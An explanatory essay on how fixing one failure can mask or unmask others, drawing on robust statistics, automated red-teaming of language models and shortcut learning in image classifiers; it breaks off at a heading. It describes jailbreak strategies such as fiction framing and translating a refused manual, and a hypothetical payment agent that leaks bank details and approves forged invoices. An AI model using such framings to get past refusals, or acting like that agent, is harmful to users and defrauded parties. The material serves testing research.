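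Some bad points may remain after filtering, which removes only enough of them to limit their effect on the estimate. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues explain in *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination* (2024) that the standard filter has to tolerate some excess variance, because a stricter threshold might delete too many good points. The remaining bad points can still move the mean by an amount proportional to ε√log(1/ε).

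More sophisticated filters can reduce this error, but no method can eliminate it. Two clean distributions with slightly different means can look identical after an adversary corrupts them, so even with unlimited data, the error can be about as large as ε.

### The assumptions behind the guarantee

The guarantee depends on four conditions. The same proof could apply to a patch-and-retest loop only if the loop met equivalents of all four.

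**The share of bad points must be limited.** Diakonikolas and Kane define the problem for shares below one half, but some filters need a much smaller share. *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (2025) gives a limit of 1/12 for the original filter. Duchi and colleagues say that their method "fails catastrophically" once the bad share reaches the order of 1/√d. Limiting the bad points also limits the loss of good ones. If at most εn points are bad, and the algorithm deletes no more good points than bad ones on average, then it deletes at most εn good points on average.

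The proof assumes a fixed data set. The adversary can inspect all the data before choosing which points to replace, but can't change anything once the algorithm starts. Deleting a point doesn't move the others or create new ones, so the number of bad points can't rise. If deletions could turn good points into bad ones, the count of mistakes might keep rising and the proof would no longer work. A safety loop may break this assumption, because each patch changes the model that the next round tests.

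The good points must be regular in a known way, a condition Diakonikolas and Kane call stability. If any fraction ε of the good points is removed, the rest must still have a mean within δ of the true mean and a variance within δ²/ε of 1, in every direction. A smaller δ allows a more accurate final estimate. The algorithm uses stability to judge how much variance is suspicious. *Robust Generalized Method of Moments* (2021) likewise notes that its filter favours deleting bad points only if the threshold is based on the variance of the good ones.

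Proving that good data are this regular can be hard. Iakovidis and Pensia (2026), in *Fast Algorithms for Sparse PCA and Robust Sparse Estimation*, report that earlier papers misapplied a mathematical inequality when proving stability for a broad class of distributions. Those papers' guarantees had no valid proof until Iakovidis and Pensia supplied one.

Without an assumption of this kind, algorithms have weaker guarantees. *Learning Confidence Ellipsoids and Applications to Robust Subspace Recovery* (Gao, Shan and colleagues, 2025) assumes nothing about how good or bad points are distributed. Its algorithm repeatedly removes outliers to find a small ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, that contains most of the data. If a suitable ellipsoid leaves out 1% of the points, the one the algorithm finds may leave out a multiple of 10% to stay close to it in size. The result describes where most points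 are but doesn't establish which ones are bad.

The certificate is valid because the algorithm finds the largest variance in any direction, including directions nobody had thought to check. In the problem that Iakovidis and Pensia study, only directions that involve a few measurements matter, and finding the worst of these exactly is computationally hard. Their algorithm instead searches a larger set of candidates that contains all these directions and is easier to search. If it finds nothing suspicious in the larger set, it has ruled out the directions that matter too. Testing a sample of directions would not rule them all out, because the bad points could all lie along one that the sample missed.

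## How testing can hide failures

Red-teaming can miss a failure for reasons such as too few tests or poorly chosen topics. Masking is a narrower problem. Grubbs's test would have caught either spectrometer reading of 245.57 if the other had been absent. By analogy, one failure masks another if removing the first would make the same testing procedure more likely to find the second.

| Outlier test | Red-teaming |
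|---|---|
| An outlier | A failure |
| Distance from the mean | Salience |
| The yardstick, usually the mean and standard deviation | The rules for choosing the next test, ending a test and grading the result |
| Deleting an outlier | Patching a failure |

Grubbs's test can miss outliers because they affect the mean and standard deviation it uses to detect them. Red-teaming has the same weakness if the failures already found determine where testers look next, when they stop a test or how serious they think a result is.

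The comparison has limits. The analyst can see all nine readings, but a red team sees only the responses that its own tests produced, so it has usually never observed a masked failure. A failure also covers an open-ended set of prompts rather than a single point, and two testers may disagree about whether they have found one failure or several, so there is no fixed sample size from which to calculate a critical value. Finally, a patch changes the model instead of deleting an item, so the guarantees for filtering algorithms don't apply to red-teaming, even though masking can occur in both.

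### Search effort follows success

Suppose the company with the car-theft problem draws its test requests at random from a large pool. One request in ten exposes the locksmith failure, and one in a hundred the story failure. One in a thousand exposes a translation failure, in which the assistant translates a foreign-language car-theft manual that it would have refused to write.

The chance that 300 random tests expose the translation failure at least once is 1 − 0.999^300, or 26%.

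Now suppose that the testers notice the locksmith failure early and spend 270 of their 300 tests on variations of it. That leaves 30 random tests for everything else:

| Failure | Rate | Found by 300 random tests | Found by 30 random tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locksmith | 10% | almost certainly | 96% |
| Story | 1% | 95% | 26% |
| Translation | 0.1% | 26% | 3% |

Once a patch removes the locksmith failure, the testers have no failure to follow up. If they spend all 300 tests on random requests, the chance of finding the translation failure returns to 26%. The translation failure was equally common before the patch, so it is a hidden failure in the strict sense.

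A single patch may not be enough to reveal the translation failure, because testers can then be drawn to the story failure instead. In the extreme case where testers stop exploring as soon as anything works, they find the translation failure only if they meet it first. The chance of this is 0.9% in the first round, about 9% after the locksmith patch, and 26% after the story patch. This resembles stepwise removal, with each patch exposing the next most salient failure.

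Human testers who find an attack that works can decide to look for different ones, but automated red-teaming often trains the attacking model with reinforcement learning, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, usually a successful attack. In *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) explained that once the attacking model has found a few prompts that work, it soon writes little else, even if other prompts would work equally well.

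Tava (2026) later measured the narrowing in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, training an attacker and a target model together in three separate runs. Tava converted attacks on the same harmful goal into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts close together, and used the average distance between them as the measure of diversity. After 24 rounds of attacker training, diversity had fallen by 37% to 39%. Over the same period, the share of goals for which the attacker's first attempt succeeded rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%.

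The successful attacks also became more alike in strategy. The share that presented the request as fiction or a hypothetical rose from 14% in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. Part of the measured loss of diversity comes from length, because later attacks were longer and longer texts tend to have more similar embeddings. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the loss was 28% to 32%.

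Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues had already seen the collapse in a similar system at Microsoft (*Learning to Attack and Defend*, 2026). They tried two recent techniques for preventing it, but neither worked.

#### Does patching widen the search again?

In the arithmetic above, patching the dominant failure restores a broad search. In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) built a red-teaming method on this idea. At regular intervals they trained the target to refuse the prompts that had succeeded, so that those prompts no longer earned a reward. They also reset the attacker to its original state and cleared its memory of earlier attacks. The variety of attacks grew from round to round and levelled off after about five.

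They then compared this method with the same search against an unpatched target. They used the prompts from each search to safety-train a model, then tested each search's attacks on the model trained on the other's prompts. Attacks from the patching search succeeded 31.28% of the time, compared with 0.07% for the ordinary search, so the patching search had covered nearly everything the ordinary search found and much that the ordinary search missed. This is good evidence that an easily found failure can keep a search from finding others, but weaker evidence that every later failure was in the original model, because the target changed between rounds and some of the patches may have contributed.

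Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, found that patching the target had a more temporary benefit, delaying the attacker's loss of diversity without preventing it. One attacker trained against a target that received a patch after every second round, and another trained against a target that never changed. After 12 rounds, the attacker with the patched target kept 89% of its original diversity and the other kept 50%. After 24 rounds, the figures were 55% and 52%.

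There was only one run of each kind. The two runs had already diverged before the first patch, when their settings were identical, so chance may explain part of the gap at round 12.

Differences in method could reconcile the two studies' findings. Yun and colleagues reset their attacker after each patch, while Tava's attacker kept what it had learned. Tava's patches were also small, about 12 training steps each, and late in the run 57% to 65% of attacks still succeeded against the patched target. When the dominant attack still works after a patch, the attacker has little incentive to find others. Tava notes that the experiment cannot show what more extensive training of the target would have done.

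### A failure that ends the test

Many tests have several steps, and an early failure can end the test before a later failure can appear. Suppose a company tests an AI agent that pays invoices. In 80% of runs, the agent emails a supplier's bank details to the wrong person, and the tester ends the run there. If every run continued to the end, the agent would approve a forged invoice in 5% of them. If the two failures are independent, the tester sees the agent approve a forged invoice in only 20% × 5%, or 1%, of runs.

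With 50 runs, the testers have a 61% chance of never seeing the failure. If every run continued to the end, that chance would be 8%.

Whether the test result is accurate depends on what stops the run after the leak. If the leak makes the agent crash, the crash also prevents it from approving forged invoices in real use, so 1% is the correct rate until someone fixes the crash. But if only the tester stops the run, the agent in real use leaks the bank details, carries on, and approves forged invoices in 5% of runs, five times the rate measured in testing.

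Early stopping also distorts the saved-model comparison, making it look as if the patch strengthened a later failure. Out of 100 runs each, the saved agent approves one forged invoice and the patched agent approves five, but only 20 of the saved agent's runs reach the invoice, while all 100 of the patched agent's do. Counting only the runs that reach the invoice gives both agents a failure rate of 5%. This correction can still mislead if the two failures tend to occur in the same runs, because the runs that get past the first step are then unusually safe.

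Automated systems often stop early to save computing time. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their attacker using multi-turn attacks that end as soon as a response scores above 0.9 out of 1 for harmfulness. This works for training an effective attacker, but it would give an incomplete survey of a model's failures, because a conversation that ends on the second turn cannot expose a failure that takes four turns to appear.

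A test that stops after the first turn can miss less safe responses later in the conversation. In *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) had an attacking model hold five-turn conversations with six open models. For four of the six, the average safety of the responses fell with every turn.

#### The same problem in software

Software engineers have long dealt with faults that hide one another. In the simplest case, a crash stops a program before it reaches code that contains other faults. A frequent fault can also hide a rarer one from fault-finding tools. Many of these tools rank lines of code by how often each line runs in failed tests compared with successful ones. Suppose that 100 tests fail, 90 because of one fault and 10 because of another elsewhere in the program. The line with the rarer fault may run in only 10 of the 100 failed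 tests, so it ranks low. After a programmer fixes the common fault, that line runs in all 10 remaining failures and moves to the top of the list.

Al-Bataineh, in *Debugging the Undebuggable*, argues that debugging and repair tools still fail on programs with several faults. How often faults interfere is less clear. *An insight of double-faults interactions in program* describes an experiment in which researchers inserted pairs of faults into the Siemens suite, a standard collection of small test programs, and looked for pairs that hid each other or that together caused a failure neither fault would have caused alone. The probability that two faults interfered in either way was below 1%, so treating faults as independent was nearly always safe.

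That figure applies to one pair of faults. A program with 20 faults has 190 pairs, and one with 100 has 4,950. If about 1% of pairs interfered, the second program would have about 50 interfering pairs. Small programs with inserted faults may also be a poor guide to language models, in which one mechanism can affect responses on many subjects.

### Grading against the worst case

Testers can also see a failure and set it aside because they found something worse at the same time. If a red team reports only its ten most serious findings, the eleventh may go unreported until the next round, after a patch has removed some of the ten.

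In automated red-teaming, this can happen inside the training formula. Bullwinkel and colleagues use group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the attacker writes several attacks on the same harmful goal and learns from how they compare. A judge gives each attack a score *r*, and the attack's advantage is

(r − mean) / σ

where the mean and the standard deviation σ come from all the attacks in the group. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, this is the ratio that Pearson and Chandra Sekar studied for outliers in 1936. A positive advantage makes the attacker more likely to write something similar again, and a negative one makes it less likely.

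Take a group of eight attacks. One scores 0.4, which means a moderately harmful response, and some of the others score 0.9. The rest score zero. The advantage of the 0.4 attack depends on its company:

| Attacks scoring 0.9 | Advantage of the attack scoring 0.4 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.65 |
| 1 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.03 |
| 4 | −0.24 |

If the moderate attack is the only one in a group of eight to succeed, it gets the highest advantage possible for a group of that size. Adding one severe attack to the group cuts this advantage by more than two-thirds. With four severe attacks, training discourages the moderate attack, even though the response it produces is just as harmful. The full method combines several scores, such as how well the attack follows its assigned strategy, but scales each one in this way. Each group contains attacks on a single goal, so a severe result on fraud does not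 directly lower the advantage of a moderate result on weapons.

Tava recorded something similar with a score of one for success and zero for failure. By the last six rounds of training against the patched target, most attacks shared the same opening words. These succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 52% for attacks with other openings. From round 17 to round 21, the attacks with other openings had a negative average advantage. The training was discouraging attacks that still worked about half the time, because the dominant kind worked slightly more often.

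At each turn of a conversation, Zhang and colleagues had their attacker propose several messages. For further training, they kept only the message that drew the most harmful response.

Failures that testers saw but overlooked because of worse ones are the easiest to recover. A developer who keeps every result can search the old records to check whether a failure that seems new had appeared before. A fixed severity scale also helps, because a result scored three out of five keeps that score when testers find a worse one.

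### Tests that don't depend on earlier finds

Testers can avoid concentrating their effort by sending random requests and recording every result. A set of 300 random requests would have a 26% chance of exposing the translation failure whether or not the locksmith failure existed, so patching the locksmith failure would not make the translation failure easier to find. Each test must also run to its end, because an early failure that stops a test can hide a later one.

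Even then, chance alone can make it look as if a patch unmasked a failure. If the company runs two rounds of 300 random tests, there is a 19% chance that the first round will miss the translation failure and the second will find it, regardless of what the company patched in between.

Random testing needs many requests to find rare failures. It takes about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of finding a failure that occurs in 0.1% of requests. It can also only find failures triggered by requests in the pool it samples from, so a pool without foreign manuals will never expose the translation failure. Developers who worry about determined attackers also need directed searches.

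One compromise is to reserve some tests for exploration, whatever the other tests find. If the company reserves 100 of its 300 tests instead of 30, the chance of finding the story failure rises from 26% to 63%, and the chance of finding the translation failure rises from 3% to 10%. That leaves 200 tests instead of 270 for the locksmith failure.

Exploration is more efficient if it covers subjects evenly. Zhang and colleagues drew up a list of risks with 71 broad dimensions and 2,255 specific entries, and generated about 128,000 test questions spread evenly over it. Suppose that the translation failure is rare overall only because few people ask for translations, and that half of all translation requests expose it. Four tests in each of 71 categories, or 284 in total, would find the failure with a probability of 94%, compared with about 25% for 284 random tests.

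Covering the categories evenly revealed large differences in safety within individual models. Meta's open model Llama-2-7B-Chat, for example, scored 96 out of 100 for safety on crime but 76 on environmental and social ethics. However, the researchers built most of the list of categories with GPT-4's help, and the method cannot set aside tests for a category that neither they nor GPT-4 thought of.

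#### Rewarding variety

Developers can also reward the attacking model for variety. Hong and colleagues added a novelty reward, which falls as a prompt becomes more similar to earlier ones in wording or meaning. The resulting attacks were more diverse than those from ordinary reinforcement learning and at least as effective.

They then attacked a version of Llama 2 that its developers had reported as giving no toxic responses on a standard set of prompts. The search found 196 prompts whose responses a classifier labelled toxic. Some of these labels look like mistakes. In one case, the model responded that a medical career was not feasible because the user was a language model, and the classifier gave that response a 94% probability of being toxic. A search that rewards novelty can find new classifier errors as well as new failures in the model being tested.

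How varied a set of attacks appears depends on how a developer measures variety. Yun and colleagues found that attackers trained for diversity could produce prompts with very different embeddings that still fell into a few categories of harm. One such attacker repeatedly generated slightly reworded requests for help finding someone's home address. But training doesn't always narrow the range of attacks. In *Forewarned is Forearmed*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) removed prompts with nearly the same meaning before each round of training, and reported that attacks became more successful with each round without becoming less diverse.

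Novelty rewards can also disrupt training. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), rewarding an attacker for variety made it slightly less successful against the kinds of targets it had trained on, but more successful against unfamiliar ones. However, adding the reward made training collapse in some configurations, including the one that had worked best without it.

*Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) describes another approach, a family of algorithms that keep an archive of solutions, vary some of them and use the results to update the archive. If the archive reserves a place for each kind of attack, a story prompt is compared only with other story prompts, so the locksmith claim's success can't push it out.

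#### Testing parts separately

Neither exploration nor variety helps when an early failure ends the test. Testers can record the failure and let the run continue, or start the run from a later point. For the agent that pays invoices, they could start each run with the email already sent correctly and then present the forged invoice. All 50 runs would then test the decision about the invoice, instead of only ten or so.

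Safeguards can also hide a model's failures from testers. If a filter blocks 80% of harmful requests and the model answers 5% of the rest, testers of the whole system see harmful answers to 1% of the requests. That figure is right for users who face the filter, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if an attacker got round it. Some government testers therefore switch off individual safeguards to examine what lies behind them.

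Testing each part of a system separately can't replace testing the whole system. For example, a filter might let through a coded request because it looks meaningless, and the model might then decode and answer it. Both parts could still appear safe when tested alone on ordinary requests.

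## How removing one learned cue changes reliance on the others

A patch can make a failure appear even if the tests stay the same, because the patch changes how the model reaches its answers. Researchers have studied one form of this closely in image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories.

Classifiers often learn shortcuts, which are cues that predict the right answer in the training data but not when the classifier is used. If most training pictures of trucks show a country road, a classifier may learn to look for the road. Its developers can train it to ignore roads, but it may then make more mistakes by relying on another shortcut, such as the cows that often stand beside the trucks in those pictures.

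### Two shortcuts in pictures of cars

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, named this problem after the arcade game in which a new mole pops up whenever the player hits one. To measure it, they built UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures that each show a car against a background, with an object to its right. A classifier must decide whether the car is an urban type, such as a sedan, or a country type, such as a truck.

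In the training pictures, the background and the object each suit the type of car 95% of the time, independently of each other. Both suit the car in 90.25% of the pictures, and neither does in 0.25%. The training set has 8,000 pictures, according to the supplement to *A Whac a Mole Dilemma*, so neither suits the car in only about 20 of them.

After ordinary training, the classifier was 97.6% accurate on this usual mix. An unusual background lowered its accuracy by 15.3 percentage points and an unusual object by 11.2, but the two together lowered it by 69.2. The classifier seems to have stayed fairly accurate when one cue was misleading largely because the other still indicated the right answer.

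Li and colleagues then tried methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts. One, Group DRO, gives extra weight in training to whichever group of pictures the classifier handles worst. It needs labels that identify the groups, and the researchers could label the background, the object or both. Their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, uses edited pictures instead of labels.

| Training method | Accuracy on the usual mix | Drop with an unusual background | Drop with an unusual object | Drop with both |
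|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both sets of labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

With only background labels, Group DRO made the classifier much better at handling unusual backgrounds but much worse with unusual objects. With only object labels, it did the reverse. Three other methods that use labels showed the same pattern in both cases.

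In all eight experiments with one set of labels, reducing the classifier's reliance on one cue made it more accurate on the hardest pictures, where both cues were misleading (last column). But it became less accurate on some easier pictures.

Methods that try to identify shortcuts without labels had a further difficulty, because the classifier learned the two shortcuts at different times. After one pass through the training data, its answers matched the background in 82.6% of pictures and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were a little over 70%. Just Train Twice trains a classifier briefly and then gives extra weight to the pictures it got wrong. Its results depended on when the first stage ended. Stopping after one pass reduced the background drop to 8.1 points but raised the object drop to 13.3, while stopping after two raised the background drop to 23.3 and reduced the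 object drop to 5.3.

The evidence from ordinary photographs is weaker. Li and colleagues found that classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, use a watermark as a sign that a picture shows a carton. Adding a watermark to every test picture cut one classifier's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. When they retrained the last layer of a similar classifier to rely less on texture, the watermark's effect on the carton category rose from 30 percentage points to 36. But ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per category, so this increase amounts to three pictures. Many of the other increases they report on ImageNet are less than 10% of the original effect.

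Last Layer Ensemble avoided the problem by training a separate final layer for each kind of edit and combining their outputs. Group DRO also improved on both shortcuts when trained with labels for both. Both methods need someone to list the shortcuts beforehand, so neither helps with a shortcut nobody has noticed.

### A rule for predicting the effect

In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) worked out exactly when reducing one shortcut causes new mistakes in a simple classifier. Each input contains a core feature, which the classifier ought to use, and several shortcuts. Each of these cues points to one of two equally common answers. The core feature points to the right answer with probability *p*, and shortcut *j* does so with probability ρⱼ. The cues are independent given the right answer.

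The salience of a cue is the logarithm of its odds of being right:

s_c = ln(p / (1 − p)) for the core, and sⱼ = ln(ρⱼ / (1 − ρⱼ)) for shortcut *j*

A cue that is right 95% of the time has a salience of ln 19, or about 2.9, and one that is right half the time has a salience of zero. The logarithm is useful because independent pieces of evidence multiply the odds, so their logarithms add. Logistic regression, a standard method that adds weighted cues to get a score, learns exactly these saliences with unlimited training data.

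Covering a shortcut means training the classifier on inputs edited so that the cue varies at random. The cue then no longer helps predict the label, so the classifier gives it no weight. The weights on the other cues stay the same.

Alavi sorts inputs into groups according to which shortcuts point to the wrong answer. If the core points to the right answer, the group's margin is

M = s_c + (saliences of uncovered shortcuts that are right) − (saliences of uncovered shortcuts that are wrong)

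The classifier is correct on the whole group if M is above zero and wrong otherwise.

The same rule holds when the core and every uncovered shortcut indicate the right answer in every training example. Many sets of weights then fit the data perfectly, and ordinary training gradually approaches the set that separates the two answers by the widest gap. Salience here is the square of a cue's size in the input, so a vivid cue counts for more than a faint one.

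#### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has to recognise a type of car. The car's shape is the core cue, with a salience of 1. The three shortcuts are the background (salience 2.5), a nearby object (2) and a watermark (0.5).

Take the pictures in which only the object is misleading. Their margin is 1 + 2.5 + 0.5 − 2 = 2, so the classifier gets them right. If its developers cover the background, the margin falls to 1 + 0.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the classifier gets them wrong. If they then cover the object as well, the margin rises to 1.5. The margins for all eight groups are:

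| Misleading cues | Nothing covered | Background covered | Background and object covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Background | 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Object | 2 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Watermark | 5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Background and object | −3 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Background and watermark | 0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Object and watermark | 1 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | −4 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

Covering the background reduces the number of groups the classifier gets right from five of eight to four. Covering the object too raises the number to eight, although the classifier still uses the watermark.

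Covering a shortcut breaks a group only if that shortcut was pointing to the right answer there and

0 < M ≤ sⱼ

where *M* is the margin beforehand. The left side means that the classifier was correct, and the right side means that it needed this shortcut's help. Pictures with only a misleading object had a margin of 2, less than the background's salience of 2.5, so they failed when the background stopped counting. Pictures with only a misleading watermark had a margin of 5 and stayed correct.

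The worst group can't get worse in this way. It is always the group in which every uncovered shortcut is misleading, so its margin is the core's salience minus the saliences of all the uncovered shortcuts. Covering a shortcut removes its salience from the subtraction and raises the margin. In the example, the lowest margin rises from −4 to −1.5 and then to 0.5. But the classifier gets every picture in the worst group wrong until the margin passes zero, so a developer who measures only accuracy in that group will see no progress after covering the background.

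Removing one cue may even temporarily increase errors in ordinary use. Suppose the cues are right as often in use as in training, and consider only pictures in which the car's shape points to the right answer. With nothing covered, the classifier gets 3.4% of them wrong. After its developers cover the background, it gets 11.9% wrong, because it now misclassifies every picture with a misleading object. After they cover the object as well, it gets none wrong.

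Relying only on the core cue, here the shape, lowers accuracy when that cue is unreliable. At a salience of 1, the shape indicates the right answer only 73% of the time. The original classifier is right on 92% of all pictures, but the final one is right on only 73% because it no longer uses the background and object to correct for a misleading shape.

#### Did the patch create the failure?

The classifier saved before the patch gets every picture with a misleading object right, while the patched one gets them all wrong, so the failure is new by this comparison. But the patch didn't change the weight on the object, which had a salience of 2 throughout; before the patch, the background had been cancelling the object's effect.

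"Relying more on another shortcut" can therefore mean different things. In Alavi's main setting, the object's weight stays the same, but the object determines more of the answers. When the training data contain no exceptions, removing the background also increases the object's share of the total weight, but every other remaining cue's share grows by the same factor. Either way, the developer sees more mistakes caused by the object.

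### Finding shortcuts in order

The classifier gets every group right exactly when the core's salience is greater than the total salience of the uncovered shortcuts. Covering the most salient shortcuts first takes the fewest patches. In the example, covering the background and object leaves a total shortcut salience of 0.5, which is below the core's 1. Covering the object and watermark also takes two patches but leaves 2.5, so the classifier still fails whenever the background is misleading.

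Alavi's procedure, PEEL (Propose–Edit–Evaluate–Learn), finds shortcuts by changing them and watching the classifier's score:

1. Propose kinds of edit, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark.
2. Apply each kind to a set of inputs. An automatic validator rejects edits that seem to have changed the right answer.
3. Measure how much each kind of edit changes the score on average, and compare this with the effect of irrelevant edits, such as a slight change of contrast.
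4. Check a sample of accepted edits for each kind that has a larger effect, and discard the kind if the validator may have let through too many bad ones.
5. Retrain the classifier on edited inputs and return to step 2. Stop when no new kind of edit has a larger effect than the irrelevant ones.

Randomising a shortcut reverses it half the time and otherwise leaves it unchanged. A reversal changes the score by twice the shortcut's salience, so the average change equals the salience. Randomising the background, object or watermark would change the example classifier's score by an average of 2.5, 2 or 0.5 respectively. If the developers cover only the top-ranked shortcut in each round, they will cover the three in that order, which is also the quickest order.

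#### Two stopping rules

PEEL's stopping rule depends on changes in the score. In Alavi's model, it never ends the loop while the classifier still uses an uncovered shortcut. But it can let the loop run longer than necessary. In the example, the loop would go on to cover the watermark even though the classifier already labels every group correctly.

A rule that takes less work to apply is to stop when no edit changes any of the classifier's answers. With logistic regression and unlimited data, this rule stops at exactly the right point. Once the background and object no longer count, the watermark, with a weight of 0.5, cannot reverse an answer determined by the car's shape, which has a weight of 1.

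When the training data contain no exceptions, the less demanding rule can stop too early. Suppose the core has a salience of 1 and two shortcuts have saliences of 0.8 each. All three point to the right answer on every available input, so the margin is 2.6. Reversing either shortcut alone reduces the margin to 1, which doesn't change the answer, so the loop ends at its first step, before it has covered anything. Reversing both gives 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, and the classifier fails. The two shortcuts hide each other much as the two spectrometer readings of 245.57 did.

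Alavi studied a neural network with eight shortcuts. Randomising one of them changed at most 1.3% of the network's answers, because the other seven still indicated the same answer. A rule for detecting shortcuts based on answers found none in three of five runs, while a rule based on scores found all eight in every run.

Red teams usually record whether an attack succeeded, which is closer to the rule based on answers. If several cues are each enough to make a model decline, removing any one of them may never produce an unsafe response, and the tests would not detect that the model's refusals had weakened. A developer who can measure how likely the model was to comply might notice the weakening before an unsafe response occurs.

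#### What a completed loop guarantees

Alavi also derives an upper limit on the error rate of any trained classifier, whatever its design. The limit is roughly the error rate on ordinary inputs plus the highest rate at which any single kind of edit changes the classifier's answers, with allowances for sampling error and for the validator's mistakes. It held in all 200 simulated trials and in every test on neural networks, but it is loose. For classifiers of bird photographs, the limit was about 8% or 9%, while the measured error was below 2%.

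The limit applies only to the kinds of edit that someone proposed, made one at a time. For one simulated classifier, adding up the separate effects of two edits gave an error rate of 52%, but making both edits together produced an error rate of 100%. The limit also holds only if the validator doesn't favour edits that leave the classifier's answers unchanged. When the simulated validator rejected 90% of the valid edits that changed an answer, the limit was wrong in 98% of trials.

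Training data alone can't show which cue is the core one. If car shape and background each predict the answer in the same data, one person could call the shape the core cue and another the background. When the two cues point to different answers in a picture, any classifier that is right by one person's definition is wrong by the other's. Anyone using the procedure therefore has to know, from outside the data, what the right answer depends on.

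### When the patch contains mistakes

The validator sometimes accepts an edit that changed the core. For example, an edit meant to replace only a car's background might also turn the sedan into a truck, while the label remains "sedan". Training on such pictures teaches the classifier to treat the car's shape as less reliable than it is.

If a share δ of the training inputs have this fault, the core's apparent reliability falls from *p* to p(1 − δ) + (1 − p)δ. All groups remain correct as long as δ is below

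δ* = (p − q) / (2p − 1)

Here *q* is how often a single cue would have to be right to be as salient as all the uncovered shortcuts combined. In the example, *p* is 0.731. With only the watermark uncovered, *q* is 0.622, and the classifier can tolerate bad edits in up to 23.5% of its training data. With all three shortcuts covered, *q* is 0.5 and the tolerance rises to 50%. Leaving shortcuts uncovered therefore also makes the classifier more sensitive to mistakes in the patch.

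The classifier's tolerance of faulty edits can vanish if the original data contain no exceptions. In a faulty edit, the core then points to the wrong answer while every uncovered shortcut points to the right one. To fit that example perfectly, the classifier has to rely more on the shortcuts than on the core. In a simulation, one faulty edit among 1,000 inputs reduced accuracy on the worst group to zero after 873 training steps. A penalty on large weights, which discourages the classifier from fitting every example perfectly, restored some tolerance. With a strong penalty, the classifier tolerated up to 30 faulty edits.

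Neural networks were less brittle than this but still sensitive. Alavi trained one to distinguish land birds from waterbirds in photographs with two shortcuts, the background and a watermark. With only the background covered, faulty edits in 5% of the data reduced worst-group accuracy from 93.4% to 63.4%. The theory had predicted a tolerance of 10%. Alavi later found that the formula did not account for the unequal numbers of the two kinds of bird. A corrected version gave 3%, which fits the results, but Alavi derived it after seeing them.

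### Tests of the theory

Alavi first checked the rule on simulated data that met its assumptions. For 200 random sets of three shortcuts, the simulations covered one shortcut at a time and recorded the effect on each group, giving 19,200 comparisons. The theory correctly predicted whether accuracy would rise, fall or stay the same in 99.4% of them. Of the 813 declines it predicted, 98.4% occurred. These results confirm the mathematics but are only weak evidence about real networks, because the data came from the same model as the theory.

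Next, Alavi trained neural networks to tell cats from dogs in small pictures that contained four artificial shortcuts: a patch in the corner, a colour tint, a border and a faint striped pattern. Each shortcut matched the right answer 95% of the time. A network trained in the usual way was 99.2% accurate on similar pictures but got every picture wrong when the most damaging combination of shortcuts pointed to the wrong animal.

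Alavi trained networks with every combination of shortcuts covered, five times each, and measured how accuracy changed when one more shortcut was covered. The change was statistically significant in about 72% of the 512 comparisons, and 97.6% of those significant changes were in the predicted direction. When the newly covered shortcut had been helping and another was still misleading, accuracy fell by an average of 32.7 points.

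Progress on the worst group was almost invisible until the end:

| Shortcuts covered | Average worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% |
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.7% |
| 3 | 6.3% |
| 4 | 70.9% |

Recognising the animals was harder for the networks than using any one of the shortcuts, so a single uncovered shortcut was usually enough to cause errors. Covering all four shortcuts also reduced accuracy on ordinary pictures from 99.2% to 73.0%.

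Contrary to prediction, covering another shortcut lowered accuracy by an average of 8.5 points on groups whose misleading shortcuts no longer had an effect. Most of the loss came when training covered the last shortcut. Alavi attributes the loss to pictures in which the animal was hard to recognise and the remaining shortcuts had been supplying the right answer.

Protection also didn't spread to shortcuts that the training hadn't covered. In the experiment with eight shortcuts, training that covered four of them reduced accuracy from 89.7% to 47.3% on pictures where the only misleading shortcuts were among the other four. Accuracy fell significantly in 11 of the 15 groups of such pictures and improved in none.

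The trade-off was much better in the bird photographs, where the side effect was small compared with the gain. Covering the background reduced accuracy on pictures with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%, and covering the watermark reduced accuracy on pictures with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. But covering the background alone raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, and covering both raised it to 98.2%.

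#### A cue that became more salient

In one of the five runs with cats and dogs, the network barely used the striped pattern at first. Randomising the stripes changed its score by 0.08 on average. After the developer covered the other three shortcuts, the same edit changed the score by 2.97.

This can't happen in the linear theory, because covering one shortcut leaves the others in the same proportions. Here the network learned to use a cue it had almost ignored, so the failure itself grew stronger rather than only losing what had offset it. The result also violates an assumption of robust outlier filtering, that deleting one point doesn't change the others. PEEL still found the stripes because it tested them again after retraining. A developer who had ruled them out after the first round would have missed them.

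*MiMu* (2025), which describes a method for reducing several shortcuts at once, suggests as a hypothesis that a model trained with strong and weak shortcuts together may rely less on the strong ones. It calls the effects of such interactions unknown.

#### Partial removal

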